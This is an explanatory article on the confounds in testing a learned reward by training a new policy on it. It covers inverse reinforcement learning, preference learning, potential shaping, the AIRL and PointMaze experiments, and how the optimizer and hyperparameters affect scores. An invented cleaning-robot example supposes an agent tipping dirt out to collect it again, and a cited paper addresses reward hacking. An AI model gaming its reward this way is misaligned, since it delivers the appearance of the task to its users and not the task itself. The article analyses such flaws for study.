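# Confounds in testing a learned reward by training a new policy on it

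## What it means to test a learned reward by training a new policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function sets the reward by assigning a number to each step the agent takes. For a video game, a programmer can write this function in one line that gives one unit of reward for each point scored. Nobody knows how to write one for driving considerately or summarizing a document well, so researchers fit a reward function to human data instead. The result is called a learned reward, and someone then has to check whether it is any good.

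Researchers usually test a learned reward indirectly, by training a new agent on it and measuring how well that agent does the intended task. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the "rollout method" (a rollout is a recorded run of an agent) and note that the earliest work on learning rewards from demonstrations already used it. The agent's score depends on how it was trained as well as on the learned reward.

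### States, policies and returns

The standard model of a task in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition distribution T(s′ | s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R(s, a, s′). The transition distribution, often called the dynamics, gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. In a maze, the state is the agent's position, the actions are moves, and the dynamics leave the agent where it was if it moves into a wall. M denotes the environment, which is the MDP without its reward function.

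A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the return of the trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards. Averaged over all the trajectories that the policy might produce, this is the expected return:

J_R(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now. A policy is optimal for R in M if no other policy has a higher J_R in M, and several policies can be optimal.

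The subscript on J matters because any policy can be scored with any reward function, including one that it wasn't trained on. In this test, the new policy is trained on the learned reward, R̂, and scored with the true reward, R, which defines the task.

### Where learned rewards come from

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the problem with the assumption that the observed behavior is optimal, and began by characterizing every reward for which a given policy is optimal. There is always more than one such reward. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration.

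Algorithms therefore need another principle for choosing. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes maximum causal entropy as the most popular formulation. This formulation models the expert as maximizing return plus a bonus for randomness, so better behavior is more likely but not certain. When the dynamics are deterministic, each feasible trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its return, so one extra unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The algorithm then looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely.

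The other main source is preference comparisons. A person looks at two short segments of behavior, σ₁ and σ₂, and picks the better one. To turn such choices into a reward, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp(R̂(σ₁)) / [ exp(R̂(σ₁)) + exp(R̂(σ₂)) ]

Here R̂(σ) is the sum of R̂(s, a, s′) over the steps of the segment. If two segments have equal sums, each is chosen half the time. A segment is chosen 73 percent of the time if its sum is one unit higher than the other's, and 95 percent of the time if it is three units higher. Fitting R̂ means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

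*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure as a loop. The current policy acts in the environment and adds segments of its behavior to a store, and a labeler compares random pairs from the store. The algorithm then refits the learned reward R̂ to all comparisons so far, and the policy trains further on the updated R̂. Developers of large language models have used preference-based reward learning of this kind to make models more helpful and better at summarizing.

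Such a loop produces a learned reward and a policy that trained while the reward was still changing. McKinney and colleagues call that policy the sampler because its behavior supplies the samples for fitting the reward. Many methods that learn a reward from demonstrations also have a sampler.

### The retraining test, step by step

The procedure is short.

1. Learn R̂ from demonstrations, preferences or other data.
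2. Freeze R̂, so that nothing in the later training can change it.
3. Initialize a new policy, in the plainest version with random weights.
4. Train the new policy on R̂ alone.
5. Run the trained policy and compute its return under R.

McKinney and colleagues call the new policy the relearner. It may train in the environment where R̂ was learned or in a changed one, with a wall moved or a robot's leg shortened. In symbols, the test reports

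score = J_R(A(R̂, M))

where A, the optimizer, is whatever turns a reward function and an environment into a policy. The name of an algorithm does not pin A down. A also includes the hyperparameters (settings such as the step size, which the experimenter fixes beforehand), the size of the policy network, the number of training steps, the way the agent explores, the policy it starts from and the random seed. M comes in twice, since the policy both trains and receives its score there.

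In this formulation, a learned reward has a separate score in a given environment for each choice of A, so two laboratories that test the same frozen R̂ can report different numbers without either making a mistake. The numbers can also differ by chance alone, which is why experimenters average over several seeds.

Theoretical work tends to leave A out. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) defines how well a reward transfers across a set of dynamics by the largest loss over that set. The loss for each member is the best achievable value under the true reward minus the true value of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward, where values include the entropy bonus. This definition uses an exactly optimal policy where an experiment would use the policy that A produces. The difference hardly matters in a small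 MDP with known dynamics, because a computer can find the optimum. Nobody can find it for a simulated robot or a language model, so the experimenter has to run some particular A.

Step 5 also needs R, but the reward was learned because nobody could write R down. Benchmarks avoid this problem by using a task whose reward is known. The experimenter uses R to train an artificial expert or to answer the comparisons, hides R from the learner, and then uses it again for scoring. Where no R exists, Gleave and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's makers fit a substitute to a much larger set of human data.

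### Why train a second policy at all

If the sampler, the policy trained during reward learning, does the task well, that does not prove the reward is good. It is tempting to judge the reward this way because retraining takes a lot of compute and the sampler is already trained.

The sampler's success shows only that reward and policy, changing together, arrived at good behavior. At each stage R̂ only had to correct the mistakes the sampler was making then, and nothing forced it to keep penalizing mistakes the sampler had stopped making. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) report in an appendix to *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that inverse reinforcement learning methods commonly learn rewards that explain behavior only near the current policy, which makes a reward taken from the end of training hard to optimize from scratch. As a partial remedy, they kept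 samples from the previous 20 iterations in the data that the reward was trained to distinguish from the expert's. McKinney and colleagues later showed that a new policy can fail when trained on a reward whose sampler had done well.

Someone who only needs a policy for the original environment can keep the sampler and discard R̂. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but they deny that such a method has learned a reward and would call it, at most, a way of learning policies from preferences. People want the reward itself because they hope to reuse it with a more powerful algorithm, with a different agent architecture, or in an environment without demonstrations. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If someone moves a wall, a policy that has learned to pass it on the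 left is useless, but a reward for reaching the goal still works.

That claim is about new agents and new environments, so a test of it has to include both. On their paper's project page, Fu, Luo and Levine compare the traditional evaluation, in which an agent optimizes the learned reward in the training environment, to "testing on your training set".

### Rewards that differ and still agree on what is optimal

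It might seem simpler to skip the training and compare the numbers that R̂ and R assign to the same steps. The trouble is that very different numbers can call for the same behavior. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified two changes to a reward that leave the optimal policies as they were. One can multiply the reward by a positive constant λ, and one can add potential shaping, a term built from any function Φ that assigns a number to each state:

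R̂(s, a, s′) = λ R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with λ > 0

Scaling multiplies every policy's return by the same λ, so the ranking of policies does not change. Shaping does not change the ranking either. The shaping terms cancel in pairs along a trajectory, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. The first term shrinks to zero as T grows, and the second depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not choose.

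Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with Φ equal to c/(γ − 1) everywhere. The argument needs long trajectories, because in an episode that stops after a few steps, the remaining term γᵀΦ(s_T) can favor one ending over another. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse that any other change to the reward can make a suboptimal policy look best in some MDP, unless one assumes more about the MDP.

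An experiment by Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, illustrates how misleading a learned reward's raw values can be. They fitted a reward in a small grid where an agent must reach a goal block, then moved that reward to a grid with two goal blocks. The true reward was 1 on a goal and 0 elsewhere, while the learned reward was near 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. Although the learned values look wrong, new policies trained on the two rewards earned almost identical true returns, probably because the learned reward on those steps is roughly the true one, shrunk and shifted down.

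Shaping preserves the set of optimal policies but can change the course of training. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner receiving shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose Q-values (its running estimates of the return from each action) start at the potential Φ. Shaping can therefore speed up or slow down training, depending on the choice of Φ. So two rewards with identical optimal policies can get different scores in a retraining test if training stops before either policy is optimal.

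Shaping causes another problem when the environment changes. It preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics as long as Φ(s′) refers to the state the agent actually reaches. But many learned rewards take only the state and action as input, so their shaping uses the potential of the state that the action led to in the training environment. Fu and colleagues give an example with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, both with reward 0. Returning to S gives +1 from A and −1 from B. An equivalent reward gives +1 for choosing a in S, −1 for choosing b, and 0 for returning (the potential is 0 at S, 1 at A and −1 at B). Both rewards have the same optimal policy in this environment. If the actions are swapped so that a leads to B, the second reward still gives +1 for a. An agent that optimizes it perfectly then visits B repeatedly and receives a true reward of −1 on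 each return to S.

Villin and colleagues note that potential shaping is one of the changes to a reward that cannot be identified from demonstrations in a single environment, however many trajectories the expert supplies. Demonstrations under different dynamics do help. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a reward learned from two or more experts transfers to any dynamics if the experts' dynamics differ enough. Fu and colleagues had only one environment to learn from, so they restricted the form of the reward instead.

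### The moved wall and the disabled ant

Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, trains a sampler against a classifier. The classifier learns to separate the expert's steps from the sampler's, and the sampler trains to make its steps pass for the expert's. The classifier's output has a fixed form,

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / [ exp(f) + π(a | s) ], with f = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

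in which π is the sampler and g and h are learned functions. The h terms have exactly the shape of potential shaping, so they can absorb it and leave g as the reward proper. Because g takes only the state as input, it has no way to store a preference for particular actions. If the dynamics are deterministic and link all the states in a certain way, and if the true reward also depends only on the state, then at the optimum g equals the true reward plus a constant. For comparison, the experiments include a version of AIRL in which g takes the action as well.

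Fu and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment on random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions, small enough to solve by soft value iteration, a method that computes the optimal entropy-regularized policy when the dynamics are known. They learned a state-only reward and a state-action reward, drew new dynamics, and solved for a new policy with each. The state-only reward gave optimal performance. The state-action reward gave a policy barely better than random moves, and because the solver was nearly exact, this failure must have come from the reward.

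The two larger tasks follow the five steps of the retraining test in a changed environment. In the first, a point in a two-dimensional maze must get around a wall to reach a goal. The opening is on the left while AIRL learns the reward and on the right while the new policy trains. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", must run forward. For the test, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled the robot's two front legs, so the old gait no longer works.

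The optimizer for both was trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The policy was a network with two layers of 32 units. The weight on the entropy bonus was 1.0 in the maze and 0.1 for the ant. The hyperparameters came from a grid search. The experts were also trained with TRPO, using the true reward. The scores are mean true returns over five runs, and higher is better.

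| What produced the policy | Maze, wall moved | Ant, legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| TRPO on AIRL's state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| TRPO on AIRL's state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| TRPO on GAN-GCL's state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| TRPO on GAN-GCL's state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy, moved over without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

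GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that applies its classifier to whole trajectories instead of single steps. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) copies the expert's policy but does not recover a usable reward.

The bottom row shows why it can be useful to learn a reward instead of only copying a policy. GAIL's policy was near optimal on the intact ant but could not move the disabled one forward at all. The new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned a gait that nobody had demonstrated, in which the ant turns itself around and crawls on its two hind legs. In the maze, the state-action reward did no better than the copied policy because, according to Fu and colleagues, it favored the old path, which the wall now blocks. The GAN-GCL rows are weaker evidence about shaping because that method also performed poorly in the original tasks.

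The top row is a control, J_R(A(R, M)) in the changed environment, where the same optimizer trains on the true reward. Without it, the other numbers would be hard to interpret. In the maze, AIRL's state-only reward comes within 0.37 of the control, which leaves little to explain. For the ant, the difference is 185 points, and the new policy scores only about halfway between GAIL's failed transfer and the control. Perhaps g was an imperfect copy of the true reward, and even a flawless optimizer would have fallen short. Or g may have been good enough but harder for TRPO to optimize than the true reward. The control shows that TRPO can reach 315.5 on the disabled ant when it trains on R, but nobody measured how close it came to the best policy for g.

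## How one test score mixes errors in the reward with failures of training

The disabled ant's score could be blamed on either the learned reward or TRPO, and every retraining test raises the same doubt about whether the reward or the training is at fault. Gleave and colleagues use this doubt to argue against the rollout method in general, because it can both reject a good reward (a false negative) and accept a bad one (a false positive).

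### False negatives

The test can produce a false negative, a low score for a good reward, because it measures the policy that training produced, which may not be optimal for the learned reward. Reinforcement learning often stops well short of the optimum, even when the reward is exactly right, and a policy that is far from optimal for a good reward can earn a low true return.

Few researchers would dispute any of these steps. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes deep reinforcement learning as unstable, often very sensitive to its starting point and difficult to reproduce.

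An experiment by Michaud and colleagues shows that a low score can be hard to interpret. They fitted a reward network to the true reward of Breakout, an Atari game in which a ball knocks out blocks, using data from an expert's play. The network output 1 and 0 at the right times in the play they checked. Yet a policy trained on it for 10 million steps earned a true return of 141.9, while a policy trained on the true reward earned 360.3. The network may have been wrong about situations the expert never got into, or small errors in its output may have slowed learning, and the two returns are consistent with either explanation.

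### False positives

False positives can occur even when training succeeds. In any one environment, many reward functions make the same behavior optimal, and only a few match what the user wants. The test measures only the behavior, so it can't distinguish the matching rewards from the others.

Gleave and colleagues give an example with three states that an agent can reach. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent that optimizes the learned reward goes to A, as the user wants, so the reward passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state. If the true rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, the agent scores 2 out of a possible 2 in the first case and 0 out of a possible 1 in the second.

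The other example is a grid of nine cells with two hand-written rewards, named Path and Cliff. When every move succeeds, both rewards have the same optimal policy, which follows the middle row. When the agent may slip sideways, the optimal policy for Cliff follows the top row instead, which incurs a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of a drop with a penalty of 4. A retraining test without slipping could therefore make the two rewards look equivalent when they are not.

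Both examples are invented, but Michaud and colleagues found a real case in their goal-block grid. The learned reward was 1 when no goal block was visible and 0 otherwise, rather than 1 for reaching a goal. The two rules agree when there is only one goal, because the agent hides the goal block by standing on it. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the learned rule by feeding the network hand-edited images. An image with no goal block got a value near 1, and an image with the agent on one of two goals got a value near 0.

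This reward still passed a retraining test in both its original grid and the two-goal grid described earlier. Michaud and colleagues then imagined an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn a true return of zero. Testing in a changed environment, as Fu and colleagues did, catches only the flaws that the particular change exposes.

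Whether these cases count as mistakes depends on what the experimenter concludes from the score. The claim that the reward produces good behavior is true for the tested grid but false for the other environments where someone hopes to reuse the reward.

### Splitting the lost return in two

A little algebra separates the reward's contribution to a score from that of training. Fix the environment, and let π\* be an optimal policy for the true reward R, π̂\* an optimal policy for the learned reward R̂, and π_A the policy that the optimizer A produced from R̂. The return lost, compared with the best possible, is J_R(π\*) − J_R(π_A). Subtracting and adding J_R(π̂\*) gives

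J_R(π\*) − J_R(π_A) = [ J_R(π\*) − J_R(π̂\*) ] + [ J_R(π̂\*) − J_R(π_A) ]

The first bracket is the reward error, the true return that would be lost even if training optimized R̂ perfectly. It is never negative, because no policy has a higher true return than π\*.

The second bracket is the optimization effect, and it can have either sign. The trained policy cannot beat π̂\* on the learned reward, because π̂\* is optimal for R̂. But the bracket measures true return, and the trained policy may well do better on that. This happens when R̂ has a flaw that only thorough optimization exposes. If training ends before then, the policy still does something useful, and the optimization effect is negative.

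The total loss can't fall below zero, so a negative optimization effect can at most cancel the reward error. If R̂ is the true reward, or differs from it only by scaling and potential shaping, the reward error is zero and the optimization effect can't be negative. Any loss in a policy trained on the true reward therefore comes entirely from training.

In the false negatives that Gleave and colleagues describe, the reward error is small and the optimization effect is large and positive. In their false positives, the reward error is zero in the tested environment but positive in some other environment. A bad reward can also pass the test if incomplete training cancels a large reward error in the tested environment. The algebra allows this case, but their argument leaves it out.

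When R̂ has several optimal policies, they can differ in true return, so the split also needs a convention for which one π̂\* denotes. Suppose the best true return is 100, R̂ has two optimal policies with true returns of 90 and 20, and training ends at the second. The total loss is 80. If π̂\* is the first policy, the reward error is 10 and the optimization effect is 70. If π̂\* is the second, the reward error is 80 and the optimization effect is 0. When R̂ is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so the reward error can be anything from zero to the largest possible loss.

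When several policies are optimal under the learned reward, an experimenter can report the full range of their scores, or only the lowest, which treats the ambiguity as a fault in the reward. Adding an entropy bonus instead makes the optimal policy unique, because the bonus spreads probability evenly over equally good actions. McKinney and colleagues solved for this kind of policy in their experiments on small grids.

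### How a weak optimizer can rank two rewards the wrong way round

Suppose someone wants a robot to clean a room, and the best possible true return is 100. A good learned reward is positive only when the whole room is clean. Its optimal policy has a true return of 95, but a weak optimizer rarely gets the room fully clean, so it has little to learn from and reaches only 40. A flawed learned reward is positive whenever the robot picks up a piece of dirt. Its optimal policy is to tip the dirt out and collect it again, which has a true return of 10. The weak optimizer learns to pick up dirt but never learns to tip it out, and reaches 70.

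| | Good reward | Flawed reward |
|---|---|---|
| True return of the reward's optimal policy | 95 | 10 |
| True return after weak training | 40 | 70 |
| Reward error | 5 | 90 |
| Optimization effect | 55 | −60 |
| Total loss | 60 | 30 |

A retraining test with the weak optimizer ranks the flawed reward first, with a score of 70 against 40. An optimizer strong enough to reach both optima would rank it last, with 10 against 95. Running more seeds does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the total loss more precise, without separating the reward error from the optimization effect. A loss of 30 could also come from a perfect reward with an optimization effect of 30.

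These numbers are invented, but a recent experiment may show the same pattern. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to repair faulty rewards, then trained new policies from scratch on the repaired versions. The new policies came close to optimal in all three simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic management and glucose monitoring). In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when training ran for substantially more steps than the repair process had used. The repaired glucose reward would therefore have passed a test that stopped at the usual number of steps.

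One would expect a drop like this if the shorter training had a negative optimization effect. Unstable training could also produce it, which can be checked by seeing whether the learned return kept rising while the true return fell. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as the repair used. That keeps the policy good, but the good score then depends on both the reward and the training budget.

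*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) makes the same objection as Gleave and colleagues, that scoring optimized policies conflates flaws in the reward with flaws in the policy search. It extends the objection to off-policy evaluation, meaning methods that estimate a policy's return from recorded data. These methods are attractive where running an untried policy would be dangerous, as in driving or health care. But the policy being evaluated still comes from an optimizer, so the estimate reflects flaws in both the reward and the policy search, along with its own error.

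### Retraining in PointMaze

Gleave and colleagues also ran the retraining test in PointMaze, their name for the moved-wall maze of Fu and colleagues. They trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for one million steps on each reward with nine random seeds.

Gleave and colleagues compared several ways of learning the reward: regression, which fits a network directly to the true reward's values; preference learning, where the true reward determines each comparison; and the state-only and state-action versions of AIRL. They call AIRL's sampler the generator.

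The table gives mean true returns, with 95 percent confidence intervals from the paper's appendix in brackets. Values closer to zero are better.

| Reward used for training | Generator, training maze | New policies, training maze | New policies, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | none | −5.19 (−6.04 to −4.46) | −6.59 (−7.14 to −5.82) |
| Regression | none | −5.47 (−6.26 to −4.70) | −6.30 (−6.83 to −5.63) |
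| Preference learning | none | −5.57 (−5.90 to −5.26) | −5.04 (−5.22 to −4.88) |
| AIRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 (−27.3 to −27.3) | −22.7 (−22.8 to −22.7) |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 (−31.7 to −29.9) | −29.0 (−29.8 to −28.0) |

In the training maze, new policies trained on the regression and preference rewards did about as well as those trained on the true reward. The AIRL rewards failed badly, even though their generators had done well. The state-only generator scored −5.43, close to the result for the true reward, but new policies trained on the finished reward scored −27.3 in the same maze.

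Gleave and colleagues blame the reward, suggesting that it was reasonable on the steps the generator took but wrong on the different steps a new policy takes as it learns from scratch. In terms of the split, this is a large reward error that the generator's success had hidden.

Several things suggest that the AIRL rewards, rather than the policy training, were at fault. PPO solved the maze with the same settings when it trained on the true reward, so the task was not too hard for it. The AIRL rewards were also much further from the true reward according to EPIC, a distance between reward functions that needs no policy training. The difference in training data fits this explanation too, since Gleave and colleagues drew the regression and preference data from a fixed distribution, while AIRL's data came from the expert and a generator that was steadily improving. Finally, the confidence interval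 for the state-only reward has zero width to the precision given, so all nine runs ended at nearly the same return. Runs that failed for different reasons would probably have had more varied returns, so the reward may have led them all to the same bad behavior, though training could also have got stuck at the same point each time.

This doesn't settle the question, though, because the generator and the new policies had different training objectives. In AIRL, the generator is trained to maximize the learned reward plus an entropy bonus, which had a weight of 1.0 in these runs. The new policies trained with an entropy coefficient of only 0.01. A reward that produces good behavior with a large entropy bonus might produce worse behavior, or be harder to optimize, with a small one. The generator's reward also kept changing during training, which may have kept the generator from getting stuck.

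In earlier work, Fu and colleagues found that their state-only AIRL reward worked almost as well as the true reward in the changed maze. But in their own version of that maze, Gleave and colleagues got −22.7 with state-only AIRL, against −6.59 with the true reward. The two groups used different implementations of AIRL, different retraining algorithms and different entropy weights. AIRL's results also vary a lot between runs. Gleave and colleagues learned the reward five times, kept the one with the highest true return, and ran all nine seeds on it. Their confidence intervals therefore measure how much policy training varies on one frozen reward, but not how much results would vary if AIRL learned the reward again. Neither group used its own optimizer to train a policy on the other's frozen reward, so the disagreement could come from the rewards or from the retraining.

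The published table gives only true returns. Comparing the learned returns of the generator and the new policies would have helped separate errors in the reward from failures of training, and anyone with the frozen reward can compute them. If the new policies earned more learned reward than the generator, the reward ranks bad behavior above good behavior. If they earned less, PPO failed to find a policy that scores as well on the learned reward as the generator does.

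McKinney and colleagues later found more direct evidence, though for rewards learned from preferences. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with the same algorithm and hyperparameters for the sampler and the relearner. For each amount of sampler training, they learned ten rewards and retrained five policies on each. More sampler training gave better samplers and worse relearners. Since the retraining procedure stayed fixed, the rewards must have made the relearners worse, but this could be because the rewards were hard to optimize or because they had bad optima.

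Their experiment in a small grid removes that doubt, because they computed the relearner's policy with a solver instead of training it, so optimization failure could hardly play a part. Some relearners still earned almost no true return although their samplers had done well. The relearners that did badly were almost as numerous as those that did substantially better than their samplers. This makes Gleave and colleagues' explanation of the AIRL result quite plausible, but does not prove it right for that particular reward.

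### When a learned reward beats the true one

In the changed maze, policies trained on the preference reward scored higher on the true reward (−5.04) than policies trained on the true reward itself (−6.59).

Chance is an unlikely explanation for this difference, even though each mean rests on only nine runs, because the confidence intervals do not overlap. The lower end of the preference reward's interval is −5.22 and the upper end of the true reward's is −5.82, a gap of 0.60. In the training maze, the intervals for the same two rewards overlap, and the true reward is slightly ahead.

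If the difference is real, it must come from optimization. Training on the true reward involves no reward error, and the best possible true return is at least as high as the −5.04 that the preference policies achieved. So the policies trained on the true reward must have fallen short of the best possible return by at least 1.55 on average because PPO did not find a better policy. PPO evidently found policies with a higher true return when it trained on the preference reward.

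The spread of the results also suggests that the preference reward was easier to train on. In the changed maze, the interval for the true reward is 1.32 wide, about four times as wide as the interval for the preference reward, so the runs on the true reward were less consistent. The preference reward might have been easier because it contains some helpful shaping or because its scale suited PPO's settings better, but the experiment did not test either explanation.

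This result is only limited evidence. Intervals from nine runs tend to be too narrow, and with this many comparisons in the table, there is a fair chance that one would stand out by luck. All the preference runs also used the same learned reward. An optimization effect is the most likely explanation for this reward in this maze, but the result is not evidence that preference rewards are generally easier to train on.

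Compared with the control runs on the true reward, regression's score of −6.30 in the changed maze looks like PPO's ordinary performance there. Without the control, it might look like a modest reward error, since another learned reward reached −5.04. But the control measures PPO's losses only on the true reward, and the preference runs show that those losses can be different on another reward.

The problem is worse for rewards learned from people, because the scores come from people too. Casper and colleagues point out that human approval is then used both to train the reward and to evaluate it, so the errors in training and evaluation are correlated. If people consistently overrate confident but wrong answers, for example, a reward model will learn to overrate them, and human judges will give the resulting policy a good score. The measured loss then leaves out part of the reward error.

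Casper and colleagues also wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how robust such evaluations are to the algorithm, network architecture, amount of compute and other hyperparameters, or which of these matter most. They classed this as a tractable problem, meaning that better methods could solve it without abandoning learning from human feedback.

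## How the choice of algorithm and hyperparameters changes the result

Much of the evidence on how algorithms and hyperparameters affect a reward's score comes from rewards that people or programs wrote for small tasks. In these tasks, a computer can find each reward's optimal policy exactly, so researchers can see how much training results differ between two rewards that have the same optimal policy.

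Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, used a small grid where an agent must reach a goal and avoid lava, and its moves sometimes slip sideways. They drew about ten million rewards at random and kept the roughly 5,000 whose optimal policy was the intended one. They ran Q-learning on each for 10,000 steps, updating a table of Q-values after every step, and counted the steps at which the intended action had the highest Q-value. The counts differed considerably between rewards. All 5,000 rewards would produce the intended policy if training ran long enough, so the differences are due to optimization alone.

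A corridor of 60 states, also from their paper, shows how little two such rewards need to differ. The agent starts at one end and the goal is at the other. One reward gives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the other gives −1 for every step until the agent arrives. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that needs d steps earns 0.95ᵈ under the goal reward. Under the step penalty it earns

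−(1 − 0.95ᵈ) / (1 − 0.95) = 20 × 0.95ᵈ − 20

The second return is 20 times the first minus 20, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. But Q-learning learned faster from the step penalty. Sowerby and colleagues explain this with a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons. If all Q-values start at zero, the goal reward gives the agent no guidance until it reaches the goal by chance, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states. The step penalty lowers the Q-value of every action the agent tries, which steers it toward actions it hasn't tried. The number of steps needed then grows only with the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

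### Reward scale, learning rate and entropy

Multiplying a reward by 2 never changes which policies are optimal, but its effect on training depends on the algorithm. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, each update is the learning rate times the return times a direction of change. Doubling the reward therefore has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, and may make training faster or unstable. In Q-learning with a table that starts at zero, doubling the reward doubles every Q-value but doesn't change which action is best, so an agent that explores by occasionally picking a random action behaves as it did before.

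An entropy bonus makes the scale matter even when training is perfect. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, give the standard result that the optimal policy with such a bonus chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. If the bonus has weight α, the Q-value is first divided by α. Suppose a task lasts one step and offers two actions with true rewards of 1 and 0. With α = 1, the optimal policy picks the better action with probability

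e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73

and has a true return of 0.73. If someone doubles the reward and leaves α alone, the rewards are 2 and 0, and the probability becomes e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88. The true return rises to 0.88 although the reward contains no new information about the task. Halving α has the same effect. Longer training doesn't remove the difference, because each policy is already optimal for the objective it was given.

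The PointMaze experiment had this kind of mismatch, because the generator and the new policies were trained with different entropy weights. For an algorithm that adds the entropy bonus to the reward, switching from the generator's weight to the new policies' weight is equivalent to multiplying the reward by 100.

Learned rewards are especially exposed to this problem because their scale is partly a matter of convention. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a reward recovered from demonstrations is defined only after someone fixes a normalization. The new environment may also have a different discount factor or entropy weight from the one used for the demonstrations. Whoever runs the retraining test has to choose all of these, and may choose differently from whoever learned the reward.

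### Discounting, shaping and errors in estimated values

The discount factor determines how far ahead an agent has to plan. A common rule of thumb puts the horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99, 5 steps for γ = 0.8 and 2 steps for γ = 0.5. Planning over a short horizon is easier, but the agent may ignore a large reward that lies beyond it.

Shaping can shorten the horizon without changing the optimal policy. In the extreme case, the potential Φ(s) is the best return achievable from s. The shaped reward for an action is then, on average, zero if the action is optimal and negative if it isn't, so an agent that looks only one step ahead chooses correctly. Sowerby and colleagues measure this property with the subjective discount, the smallest discount factor such that the intended policy is optimal at that factor and at every larger one up to the environment's own. Among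 the random rewards they tested, those with a low subjective discount usually trained faster.

Adding more intermediate rewards does not always help. In the corridor, Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal every three states. With equal subgoal rewards, the subjective discount was 0.951, and Q-learning did worse than with a reward that only penalized steps and rewarded the goal. When the subgoal rewards increased toward the goal, the subjective discount fell to 0.823 and learning was much faster than with equal rewards. Apart from some preliminary runs with one other algorithm, their experiments used tabular Q-learning, so it is an open question how well the subjective discount predicts training with neural networks.

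A reward that trains a policy quickly may still be a poor one to reuse. In an experiment on random MDPs, Fu and colleagues found that AIRL's state-action reward was a shaped advantage function, meaning that it scored each action by how much better or worse it was than the policy's usual choice. A policy can maximize such a reward in the training environment with almost no planning, but the reward failed when the dynamics changed.

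Shaping can even change the optimal policy if the new policy trains with a different discount factor. Suppose the shaping term is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and the new policy uses a discount factor γ′. The terms no longer cancel, and each step leaves behind an extra reward of

(γ − γ′) Φ(s′)

If γ is 0.99, γ′ is 0.95 and the potential of some state is 100, the agent gets an extra reward of 4 each time it visits that state. Lowering the discount factor to make training more stable may therefore introduce an error into a previously harmless reward.

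Modern algorithms also estimate values with neural networks, and the estimates contain errors. Suppose two actions are worth 100 and 99. An error of 2 percent is about 2 units, enough to reverse their order. Shaping with a potential of 100 in that state makes the two actions worth 0 and −1. The difference between the best and second-best action, known as the action gap, is still 1, but an error of 2 percent is now far too small to matter.

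Sowerby and colleagues recommend rewards with a large action gap because such a gap is widely thought to protect against estimation errors. In the corridor, they report a gap of 0.0024 for the goal reward and 0.0485 for the step penalty, but the second gap is larger only because the returns differ by a factor of 20. The larger gap helps if the size of the errors is fixed, but not if the errors grow in proportion to the values, which suggests some caution in comparing gaps between rewards.

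### Normalizing the reward

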